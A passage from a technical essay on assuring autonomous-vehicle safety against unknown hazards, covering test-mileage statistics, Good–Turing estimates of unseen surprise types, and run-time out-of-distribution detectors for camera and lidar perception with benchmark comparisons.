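The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, adds that the environment and the pattern of driving must also stay the same. Koopman and Wagner warn that testers often violate this assumption by updating software during a test campaign, favoring easy miles, or choosing routes that leave out the risky parts of the ODD.

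Software updates may be the hardest problem to avoid. A retrained detector may get better at carriages and worse at cyclists, so kilometres driven with the old version are not direct evidence about the new one. The same applies to a new sensor, a different rule for combining sensors or a change to the braking logic. A thousand cars each driving 200 km a day need 58 days to cover 11.5 million km. If the company updates the software every 30 days, no version gets beyond 6 million km, which supports a claim of only 2 million km between collisions. Engineers may argue that a particular update can't affect safety and count the earlier kilometres, but the claim then depends on that argument as well as on the driving.

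The surroundings change, for example, when a service expands to a new city, runs through its first winter, starts operating at night or encounters new kinds of road user. Burton and McDermid warn that past data are an unreliable guide to future risk because both the system and its environment evolve.

The mix of roads matters too. If 90 per cent of an 11.5-million-km test took place on motorways, only 1.15 million km were on other streets. For those streets alone, the rule of three supports a claim of about 380,000 km between collisions, a tenth of the figure for the whole test.

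### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers usually have other evidence before a road test, such as design reviews and simulation results. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the road-test data, but it needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few teams could justify a complete one. With conservative Bayesian inference, they need to justify only one or two statements about the failure rate. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits those statements.

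Take the target of *D* = 3.85 million km again. Suppose the earlier evidence justifies a probability θ that the true mean distance between collisions is at least 10*D*. In the least favourable case, a good car achieves exactly 10*D*, and a car that isn't good falls only just short of *D*, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. After *d* kilometres without a collision, the probability that the car meets the target is then at least

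θ exp(−*d*/10*D*) / [θ exp(−*d*/10*D*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*d*/*D*)]

Setting this to 95 per cent gives the distance required:

| Prior probability θ of a very good car | Collision-free driving needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 million km |
| 50% | 12.6 million km |
| 10% | 22.0 million km |

Strong earlier evidence reduces the driving required by more than two-thirds compared with the rule of three, while weak evidence nearly doubles it. But the prior now includes a judgement about events nobody has seen. If engineers are 90 per cent confident because the car passed a test for every hazard on their list, and the list omits horse-drawn carriages, their prior is too optimistic. The method can't correct this error because it only finds the worst case consistent with the prior the engineers state.

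Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose rolling out a new vehicle gradually, with safe operation so far supporting each extension. A short calculation shows why small steps help. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a car has no fault that could cause a collision, and know nothing about the failure rate if it does have one. The car then covers some distance safely. If *x* is the chance that a faulty car would have got this far, the chance of covering the same distance again without a collision is

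(0.9 + 0.1*x*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*)

The lowest value is 97.4 per cent, at *x* = 0.49. It falls in the middle of the range because a much worse car would probably have crashed already, and a much better one probably won't crash in the next stretch. If the extension is only a tenth of the distance already covered, the value is at least 99.6 per cent. Both figures hold only if the new kilometres resemble the old ones, which is doubtful if the extension is to another city.

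### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory estimates the likelihood of very rare events from moderately rare ones. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For a car, the measurement could be time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Values under one second are near misses, and zero is a collision.

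Under fairly general conditions, values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that a near miss goes at least *y* seconds beyond the threshold is

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*y*/σ).

Suppose a fleet records 200 near misses in a million kilometres, σ is 0.2 seconds, and a collision lies one second beyond the threshold. The formula then predicts 0.2 collisions per million kilometres if ξ is −0.1, 1.3 if ξ is 0, and 3.5 if ξ is 0.1. The standard error of ξ from 200 near misses is about 0.07, so the data could hardly rule out any of the three values.

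A more serious problem for unknown unknowns is the assumption that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for a car that follows others too closely, but it fails for a ladder that the detector never reports. The software has no object for which to calculate a time to collision, so the log looks normal until the impact.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the risk-management company DNV, discusses another way to use situations close to failure. It considers a car following another that may brake abruptly. Almost all random tests would be harmless cases, so DNV looks for ways to concentrate testing on the rare dangerous ones while still estimating how often they occur in normal driving. To do this, engineers have to know which quantities, such as gap and speed, bring the car close to failure.

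### The chance that the next encounter is new

The missing mass, which failure rates don't measure, is the total probability of all types that have not yet appeared in a sample. Engineers can estimate it with a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

Imagine a log of *n* encounters, each assigned to a type such as "dog" or "fallen ladder". Remove one encounter and treat it as the next thing the car meets. It is new to the rest of the log only if its type appears nowhere else. Repeating this for every encounter gives the estimate:

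chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / *n*

If type *x* has probability *p*, it is missing from the log with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so it adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by *n* gives its contribution to the expected estimate, *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*, which is close to 1 for a rare type. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) proves that the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n* on average.

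With 10,000 logged encounters and 40 types seen only once, the estimated probability that the next encounter will be of an unseen type is 0.4 per cent, or one in 250. This total, called the missing mass, could come from 40 unseen types that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, or from 400,000 types that each have a probability of 1 in 100 million. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that the many published results on missing mass apply only to the total, not to individual unseen events.

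The total itself is uncertain. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true missing mass exceeds the estimate by no more than

(1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/*n*)

At 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 5.1 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from 0 to about 5.5 per cent. The upper limit is nearly 14 times the estimate. Reducing the margin to 0.4 points would take about 1.6 million encounters.

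This bound is wide because it holds for every possible distribution of types. A common approximation for large samples gives a much narrower range, with a standard error of √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of types seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. If 20 types appeared twice, the 95 per cent range is about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. That range is reasonable for planning further searches, but anyone who uses it in a safety argument should justify the approximation. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least 0.25/*n*, so a better estimator can't remove the difficulty altogether. For 10,000 encounters, the typical error in the worst case is at least 0.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate in the example.

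Most new types will be harmless, so Bubeck and colleagues count only the "interesting" ones. If 5 of the 40 types were hazardous, the chance that the next encounter is with a new hazardous type would be about 0.05 per cent, but the margin would still be 5.1 percentage points.

An algorithm developed to find dangerous contingencies in power grids draws candidates from several sources. It always draws next from the source with the highest upper limit on its undiscovered share, so a few unlucky draws don't rule out a source. A vehicle team could divide its effort between shadow mode, paid outsiders and a scenario generator in the same way. For the generator, though, the estimate is the chance that it will produce something new, which may be quite different from the chance of meeting something new on the road.

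### Types seen too few times

One appearance in the data is rarely enough to train or test a detector. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore extends missing mass to the total probability of all states seen fewer than τ times. With τ = 1, this is the ordinary missing mass, the total probability of states never seen.

Overall accuracy is then a weighted average. Suppose 20 per cent of the probability lies in poorly covered states, and a model is right 98 per cent of the time in well-covered states but only 60 per cent of the time in poorly covered ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 60 = 90.4 per cent. Even perfect accuracy in the well-covered states would raise this only to 92 per cent.

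Pal and colleagues used 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors, 1,533 from a public dataset of people wearing three sensors, and records of 275 hospital admissions. None of the data come from driving. In both the wrist-sensor data and the hospital records, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states seen fewer than five times. Pal and colleagues interpret this similarity as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine-learning systems in use.

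The match is weak evidence for that, because the result depends heavily on how finely the states are divided. In the public sensor data, defining states by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well as activity raised their number from 14 to 78, which increased the blind-spot mass even though the recordings were the same. The 95 per cent figure for the wrist sensors comes from an even finer division. The hospital states are four-character diagnosis codes, and with only 275 admissions, most diagnoses are likely to appear fewer than five times.

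The calculation also leaves out never-seen states, which matter most for unknown unknowns. Pal and colleagues present it as a Good–Turing method, but they computed their results from the observed frequencies, which give a never-seen state a probability of zero. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) sets out the general Good–Turing formula, which avoids this problem by estimating the total probability of types seen *k* times from the number of types seen *k* + 1 times.

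Suppose the log of 10,000 encounters has 40 types seen once, 20 seen twice, 12 three times, 9 four times and 7 five times. The observed frequencies give types seen fewer than five times a total probability of (40 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 12 + 4 × 9)/10,000, or 1.5 per cent. Good–Turing adds 5 × 7 to the numerator, which gives 1.9 per cent. With τ = 1, which covers only unseen types, the observed frequencies give zero and Good–Turing gives 0.4 per cent.

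A vehicle team that fixes its list of states in advance can still use the idea to find which states need more data. Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each state by the harm an error there could cause.

### When fixing each surprise barely helps

*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that repeatedly driving until something goes wrong and then fixing it may never make a vehicle safe enough if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution. In that case, there are so many rare types of surprise that together they pose a substantial risk.

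In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles, roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world. The worlds differ only in how many types of surprise they contain. The table adds the number of types seen exactly once, calculated from the Poisson distribution.

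| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Different types seen | Almost certainly all 100 | About 995 |
| Types seen exactly once | Probably none | About 990 |
| Average distance between surprises after fixing every type seen | No surprises left, in all likelihood | 1.01 million miles |

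In the scenario with 100,000 types of surprise, the developers have made nearly a thousand successful repairs and reduced the rate of surprises by 1 per cent. Halving the rate would take 69 billion miles of driving.

If each surprise counts as one observation, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new type is close to zero in the first world and 99 per cent in the second. A team can make the same calculation from its own log, and it should worry if most types of surprise in the log have still occurred only once after a long campaign.

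The argument assumes that each repair removes only one type, but learned models generalise. Training a detector on one fallen ladder may also help it detect scaffolding and pipes. If each of the 995 repairs also fixed 50 related types, together they would remove about half of all the types and double the distance between surprises to 2 million miles.

Koopman doubts that retraining works so well. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo cars to stop for school buses. Testing a repair on the scenes that prompted it proves little. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that a system that passes a fixed set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

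We don't yet know whether real surprises have such a heavy tail. Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The later essay is much firmer, saying that companies have found too many edge cases to catch them all, but it relies on recalls and news reports rather than counts of types.

A heavy tail of surprises is also compatible with a good average safety record, since a car may handle many unfamiliar situations well enough. In its published comparison with human drivers, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, or 55 fewer than the benchmark, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing only for chance, a count of three is consistent with a true reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent. This is strong evidence of safety in the places and conditions where the cars have driven, but much weaker evidence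 of safety in new ones.

An average can also hide a failure that happens every time a particular scene occurs. *Driving the long tail*, an essay by the driving-system maker Mobileye, therefore argues that a long average time between failures is necessary but not sufficient.

### Checking the log behind the estimate

All these estimates can be badly wrong if the log breaks their assumptions, and an engineer can check several of those directly.

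The Good–Turing estimate assumes that encounters are independent, and it can be too low when several encounters record the same event. If four cars pass the same fallen crate on the same afternoon, the log contains four encounters with that type, although only one crate fell. Suppose 60 types in the log of 10,000 encounters were each recorded four times in this way. Counting each event once leaves 9,820 encounters and raises the number of types seen only once from 40 to 100, so the estimate rises from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent. Overlapping recordings cause the same problem. In the public sensor data that Pal and colleagues used, each five-second recording shares half its length with the next.

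The estimate assumes that the world doesn't change, which the team can check against later encounters. If the estimate is 0.4 per cent, the fleet should meet about four new types in the next 1,000 encounters. If it meets 15, chance is a poor explanation, and the team should look for a change in the routes, the season or the traffic. The team can repeat this check every month with little extra work, because it already logs the encounters. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that the world will stay the same next month.

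The estimate depends on how the team defines "type". If every obstacle counts as "object", the log has one type and the estimate is zero. If every combination of shape, colour and lighting counts separately, nearly every encounter is new and the estimate approaches 100 per cent. For the pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix, "vehicle" would have been too broad and "white pickup towed backwards on a Monday" too narrow. A reasonable rule is to put two encounters in the same type if the same software weakness would cause both failures. The team should settle the definition before counting, then repeat the calculation with a broader and a narrower one.

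The count includes only surprises that somebody notices. If the log contains only what the car's own detector reported, it leaves out every object the detector missed. The team therefore needs another source, such as human reviewers, and can estimate how much those reviewers overlook.

A team can use capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, to estimate how many types of surprise it has not yet found. Suppose two people review the same recordings independently. The first finds 30 types, and the second finds 24, including 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60 per cent. If the second reviewer also found 60 per cent of all the types, the total is 40. Together the reviewers found 36, so about four are still missing. The team can apply the same calculation to any two search methods if it records which of them found each type.

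The estimate is too low when both reviewers notice the same easy cases and overlook the same hard ones. If a thin chain across a driveway is invisible in the recordings, neither reviewer will list it, so it adds nothing to the estimated total.

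## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the system runs

A fleet will meet things that nobody found before release, however thorough the search. A run-time monitor checks the perception software during driving and raises an alarm when the software's output may be unreliable. Most monitors calculate a novelty score for each image, object, pixel or lidar point and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A high score should mean that the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), or unlike the network's training data.

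An engineer can set the threshold using only data from ordinary driving. If 5 per cent of familiar frames score above 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Nobody can measure the detection rate this way, because that would require a representative sample of unfamiliar objects.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's highest class probability:

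novelty = 1 − maxₖ *p*ₖ

The energy score uses the raw class scores *s*ₖ from which softmax calculates those probabilities:

*E* = −ln Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

Energy is low when any raw score is high, and it rises when all of them are low. The table compares the two measures on invented scores, including some for the horse-drawn carriage from earlier.

| Object | Scores for car, pedestrian, cyclist | Highest probability | Energy |
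|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 10, 2, 1 | 99.95% | −10.0 |
| Person standing over a bicycle | 0, 5, 5 | 49.8% | −5.7 |
| Carriage that looks rather like a car | 4, 1, 0 | 94% | −4.1 |
| Carriage that fits no class | −6, −9, −10 | 94% | 5.9 |

A monitor that raises an alarm when the probability is below 90 per cent flags only the person with the bicycle, who is familiar but hard to classify. An energy threshold of −5 flags both carriages and nothing else. Energy works better here because it keeps the overall size of the scores, which softmax discards.

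Neither measure can help if the carriage gets the same scores as an ordinary car. This happens with real objects. For example, *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) shows a lidar network labelling a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high certainty.

### Distance in feature space

Before its last layer, a network represents each input as a list of numbers called features. An engineer can calculate the average features μ_c of each class *c* in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance then measures how far a new input's features *z* are from the nearest class:

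*D*² = min_c (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c)

Suppose one feature typically varies by 2 and another by 0.5, independently of each other. An input that differs from the class average by 2 in both has *D*² = (2/2)² + (2/0.5)² = 17. The second feature contributes 16 of the 17 because a difference of 2 is very unusual for it.

An object's distance from the training data in the network's feature space can reveal that it is unfamiliar even when the classifier is confident, but only if the network has learned features that distinguish it from familiar objects. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7 per cent, barely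 better than chance.

Features from a general-purpose vision model help detect unfamiliar inputs. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses features from one such model, DINOv3, and estimates how common each combination of features is within each known class. But Li, Lu and colleagues tested DINOv2, an earlier model in the series, on a difficult set of unfamiliar objects and found that the features of some overlapped so closely with those of familiar objects that no score based on those features could fully separate them.

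### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. With *M* networks, where network *m* gives the class probabilities *p*⁽ᵐ⁾ and p̄ is their average, disagreement is

*I* = *H*(p̄) − (1/*M*) Σₘ *H*(*p*⁽ᵐ⁾), where *H*(*p*) = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

*H* is entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. Suppose one network sees a carriage and assigns 90 per cent to car and 10 per cent to pedestrian, while another does the reverse. Their average is 50 per cent for each class, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each network's own entropy is 0.33, and subtracting this gives a disagreement of about 0.37. If both networks assign 90 per cent to car, the disagreement is zero, whether or not the object is a car.

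An ensemble of networks can detect objects whose label the training data did not determine, but not a mistake that all its members make. Networks trained on the same images with the same label list are likely to share many mistakes. Li, Lu and colleagues add that training on more data about familiar objects makes the members agree more, even about unfamiliar ones. An ensemble also multiplies the computation required. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that takes less computation, runs one network many times with random parts switched off.

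### Reconstruction error

A reconstruction network learns to reproduce normal inputs, or their features, from a limited set of learned patterns. It should do worse on anything those patterns don't cover. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, compare the features *f* at each place in a lidar scan with their reconstruction f̂:

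*e* = 1 − cos(*f*, f̂)

The error is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. The reconstruction network needs no class labels for its training streets, so it doesn't depend directly on a predefined list of objects. However, it may reconstruct an unusual but harmless bush badly and a strange object with familiar surfaces well.

Jiang and colleagues reduced the problem by checking the pattern of the reconstruction error as well as its size. They applied the Mahalanobis formula to the difference between the normalised features and their reconstruction. This cut false alarms from 9.8 to 1.9 per cent of normal points, at a threshold that finds 95 per cent of anomalous points.

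They also compared reconstruction with a class-based detector at the same false-alarm rate. The class-based detector missed 678 objects completely, and reconstruction found at least one point on 249 of them. Reconstruction missed 497 objects, and the class-based detector found 68 of those. Combining the two clearly helps, but by these counts both missed the same 429 objects.

### Results on road benchmarks

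Benchmarks for road anomalies mostly use two measures, average precision (AP) and FPR95. For both, a pixel or lidar point is flagged if its novelty score is above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged points that are anomalous. AP averages precision over every level of detection, from the first anomalous point found to the last, as the threshold is lowered. FPR95 is the percentage of normal points flagged when the threshold is low enough to find 95 per cent of anomalous ones.

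Random scoring gives an AP equal to the share of points that are anomalous, so AP values from different benchmarks are not comparable. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduces an image benchmark with two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 web photographs with 26 types of object, and about 14 per cent of the scored pixels are anomalous. The obstacle track has 327 road photographs with 31 types of object, including stuffed toys and tree stumps, and about 0.3 per cent of the scored pixels are anomalous.

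Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, list results by year. The rows before 2026 are now history.

| Method | Anomaly AP (%) | Anomaly FPR95 (%) | Obstacle AP (%) | Obstacle FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1 | 40.8 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| RbA (2023) | 90.9 | 11.6 | 91.8 | 0.5 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

In September 2026, Delić and colleagues reported a new best result on the obstacle track.

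Unfamiliar objects are harder to detect with lidar because an object may return only a few dozen points. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) counts 87,499 anomalous points among the 193.9 million in the validation set of Spotting the Unexpected, or 0.045 per cent. Results on that set have still improved very quickly. An object counts as found only if the overlap between its predicted and true outlines makes up more than half of their combined extent.

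| Method | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) | Objects found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks (2025) | 6.9 | 37.3 | 17.7 |
| Neural Distribution Prior (April 2026) | 74.2 | 1.4 | 50.5 |
| COVAL (2026) | 89.0 | 0.13 | 67.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues (November 2026) | 90.0 | 0.08 | 65.7 |

The newest method uses the current scan and up to four earlier ones, while the others use a single scan. It still fails to outline a third of the objects.

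Validation results may also be optimistic, because developers can check them while adjusting a method. The benchmark therefore also has a test set with hidden labels. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* that their method's AP fell from 74.2 per cent on the validation set to 61.3 per cent on the test set, and the share of objects found fell from 50.5 to 25.6 per cent. The test scenes may be harder, since the 2025 ensemble also did worse on them. Either way, a reviewer should ask for hidden-test results.

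Many image benchmarks also exclude most of each image from scoring. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on LostAndFound, a set of street images with small obstacles. When only the road region was scored, as is usual, AP was 87.5 per cent and FPR95 was 1.8 per cent. When the full frame was scored, AP fell to 0.2 per cent, close to chance, and FPR95 rose to 70.5 per cent, because the detector gave high scores to much of the scenery outside the road. A car can also exclude that scenery if it knows where the road is, but then the monitor depends on another perception component.

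The detector in the same paper runs at 75 frames a second on a small computer suitable for a vehicle, so speed need not prevent its use. But that speed is for images 640 pixels wide, while the accuracy figures are for images 2,048 pixels wide. An obstacle 20 pixels across in the larger image would be about 6 pixels across in the smaller one. Speed and accuracy figures should come from the same configuration.

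### Why almost every alarm is false

Unfamiliar objects are common in benchmarks and rare on the road. Suppose one frame in 100,000 contains a novel object, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of such frames and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. In 100,000 frames it will produce on average:

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 correct alarms
- 99,999 × 0.05 ≈ 5,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 5,300 is correct. At 10 frames a second, the monitor raises an alarm every two seconds on average, and a correct one about every three hours.

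Better detection hardly changes this, because even with perfect detection only one alarm in 5,000 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 5,000, to about one frame in 105,000.

Even the best lidar result includes too many false reports. On the validation set, the method by Jiang and colleagues outlined 1,531 objects correctly and reported 331 false ones, so 82 per cent of its reports were right. That is about one false report for every six of the 1,960 scans. If false reports were as frequent in ordinary traffic, and one scan in 100,000 contained a novel object, only about one report in 26,000 would be right. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the 331 may be real objects with badly drawn outlines.

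FPR95 has the same problem. Even at a rate of 0.08 per cent, a detector wrongly flags about 80 normal points per scan, compared with an average of 45 points that are actually anomalous.

### Filtering alarms over time

A real object usually stays in view for many frames, while some false alarms last for only one, so a monitor can wait for several alarms in a row. At a false alarm rate of 5% per frame, a run of five would have a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million, if false alarms were independent from frame to frame. At 10 frames a second, such runs would begin about once every four days of driving.

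False alarms aren't independent, though. A patch of fresh asphalt or an odd shadow can cause a false alarm in every frame until the car has passed it. If one false alarm in a hundred started a run of at least five, the filtered monitor would raise a false alarm about every 200 seconds. A team has to replay long recordings of ordinary driving to find the true figure, because it can't be calculated from a per-frame rate.

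Waiting for five alarms in a row also delays the response. The fifth frame comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car at 20 metres per second covers 8 metres in that time. A small object that the monitor detects only intermittently may never trigger all five.

Averaging scores across scans is a gentler filter. Jiang and colleagues use the vehicle's recorded motion to match each lidar point with nearby points in earlier scans, then combine the current score with the earlier ones. This raised AP from 76.1 to 83.6 per cent and cut FPR95 from 1.94 to 0.85 per cent, a useful gain but much too small to solve the base-rate problem.

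### What the vehicle should do on an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm a needless one would do. If one alarm in 5,300 is correct, responding is worthwhile only if a needless response does less than 1/5,300 of the harm that a correct one prevents. Saving a few seconds of sensor data easily meets this condition. Hard braking in dense traffic probably does not, because a driver behind may hit the car. But withholding braking for fear of false alarms can also cause harm, as the Tempe crash showed.

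A graded response is a reasonable compromise. If an alarm is weak, the car can record data and leave more room to the vehicle ahead. If the alarm persists and lies in the car's path, the car can slow down. Slowing from 20 to 15 m/s cuts the braking distance from 40 to 22.5 metres, assuming braking at 5 m/s², and gives the sensors more time. Stopping makes sense when a second source confirms an obstacle, or when the car has a safe place to stop and can't establish that the way is clear. A graded response requires a score for each pixel or point, since the planner can't locate the problem from a score for the whole frame.

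Henne and colleagues suggest that a system could ask for human help when it meets an unfamiliar input. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, object that handing over to a person is often impossible in highly automated systems, because functions such as emergency braking must react faster than people can. If a remote operator needs five seconds to understand a scene, a car can travel 100 metres before the operator responds. The operator can help once the car has stopped, so the car must first be able to reach a safe state by itself.

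### Can a system learn to detect what it has never met?

Some limits would remain even with better networks. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which continues work first published in 2022, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study when an algorithm can learn OOD detection from familiar data, and prove that in several settings none can. By learning, they mean getting close to the best possible detector, given enough data, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

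Suppose a monitor measures only height, and familiar pedestrians are between 1.5 and 2 metres tall. In one city, the unfamiliar objects are all between 1.9 and 2 metres tall, while in another they are all between 1.5 and 1.6 metres. If such objects are common enough, the best monitor flags tall things in the first city and short things in the second. But the training data contain only pedestrians and are the same for both cities, so collecting more of the same data can't help designers choose between the two monitors.

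Fang and colleagues point out that some of the conditions behind their theorems may not hold in practice. The difficulty in the example arises because familiar and unfamiliar objects overlap in height. But a camera records far more than height, and a carriage and a pedestrian look very different in a sharp image.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learning by letting the amount of training data needed depend on the situation, instead of requiring one amount that is enough for all situations. Several of the negative results then become positive. This is encouraging for research but less so for an assurance case, because a team that doesn't know the unfamiliar objects may be unable to tell whether it has enough data.

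### Looking for errors instead of novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should look for wrong outputs, whether or not the input is new. They warn that very good out-of-distribution detection results can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a 2024 study of how to set monitor thresholds, notes that even the training set usually contains images the classifier gets wrong.

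Suppose 10 of 1,000 frames are novel, and the perception system makes errors on 4 of them and on 20 of the 990 familiar frames. A perfect novelty monitor would flag only the 10 novel frames, so 6 of its alarms would be needless and it would miss 20 of the 24 errors.

Error monitoring is the better goal because errors cause the harm, but it is not clearly easier to achieve for unknown unknowns. Engineers need examples of errors to tune an error monitor, and their examples come from situations they already know about. A monitor that checks each detection for errors also has nothing to check when the detector draws no box, which is the most common failure on unfamiliar objects.

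One newer approach is to check the network's internal features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a 2026 paper on landing aircraft by camera, identifies the features that the network's output relies on. If those features are missing for an image, the system discards the output, even if the image looks normal and the output has high confidence. This could catch errors that input and output checks miss, but it doesn't help with objects the network was never trained to report.

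### Are the scores answering the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues make the broader objection that the usual scores don't measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Softmax and energy scores measure how well an input fits the known labels, while distance scores measure whether its features are unusual. Across 14 image classifiers, scores based on the classifier's output missed more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average, with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar ones. The paper calls this miss rate FPR95, a name that road benchmarks use instead for false alarms on normal pixels.

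Estimating how common an input is among familiar ones does not solve the problem either. For example, a measurement might follow a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Values of 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so they get the same density score. But a value of 2 is 7.4 times as likely among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, while a value of −2 is about 400 times less likely. An engineer who doesn't know where the unfamiliar curve lies can't calculate these ratios.

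Training a network on examples of unfamiliar objects may not help it recognise different ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network with two known classes, keyboard and porcupine, and an "unknown" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The researchers cite autonomous driving as a case where unknowns differ each time.

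The lidar results partly address this concern. Li, Xiang and colleagues created artificial anomalies by raising patches of road surface into random, irregular shapes. A detector trained with these shapes and the team's new scoring method found real chairs and buckets, which were not in its training data. The full method achieved an average precision (AP) of 74.2 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent when the only example anomalies were real unlabelled objects from the training data, such as bins and parking meters.

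Perhaps training on random shapes works because it teaches a detector to detect anything that sticks up from the road. That task is narrower and more useful than recognising everything new, and geometric checks do something close to it without learning any classes.

An appearance-based score is still unsuited to many of the recorded incidents, which involved familiar things in unforeseen combinations. For example, Mu and colleagues note that a traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane. They trained LARAD on more than 6,000 images of familiar roadside objects placed on the road. This improved detection of misplaced objects, but LARAD did worse than a competing method on very small, isolated obstacles. Misplaced objects are also only one kind of unforeseen combination. Another is a pickup being towed backwards.

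### Who chose the unknowns?

The people who assembled every test set of "unknown" objects knew what the objects were. For Spotting the Unexpected, Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 sequences with anomalies and staged 68 of them. They chose objects from outside the training data's categories and placed them on quiet roads. The other two sequences came from several hours of ordinary driving. The benchmark therefore mostly measures performance on things that researchers thought of, could carry and could safely put on a road, such as chairs and surfboards, and it includes no smoke, floodwater or loose horses.

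Benchmarks are enough for comparing two methods, because the objects need only be unknown to the network, and hidden labels stop developers from tuning a method to them. But 95 per cent detection on a benchmark is not an estimate of detection on the road, because nobody drew the objects at random from those a car will meet.

A team can get somewhat better evidence from its own log of surprises, because nobody on the team chose the objects in it. The team freezes the monitor, collects surprises that other methods find afterwards, and replays each recording through the frozen monitor. If the monitor flags 27 of 30, the estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 73 to 98 per cent. The true rate may be lower, because the sample leaves out surprises that every method missed.

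### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A vehicle or robot could use one as a monitor by giving it a camera image and a question such as "Is there anything here that needs an unusual response from a driver?" Unlike a novelty score, the answer can describe how objects relate to each other. With a good model, the answer might be that a truck is towing a pickup backwards, or that a hose across the road means firefighters are at work.

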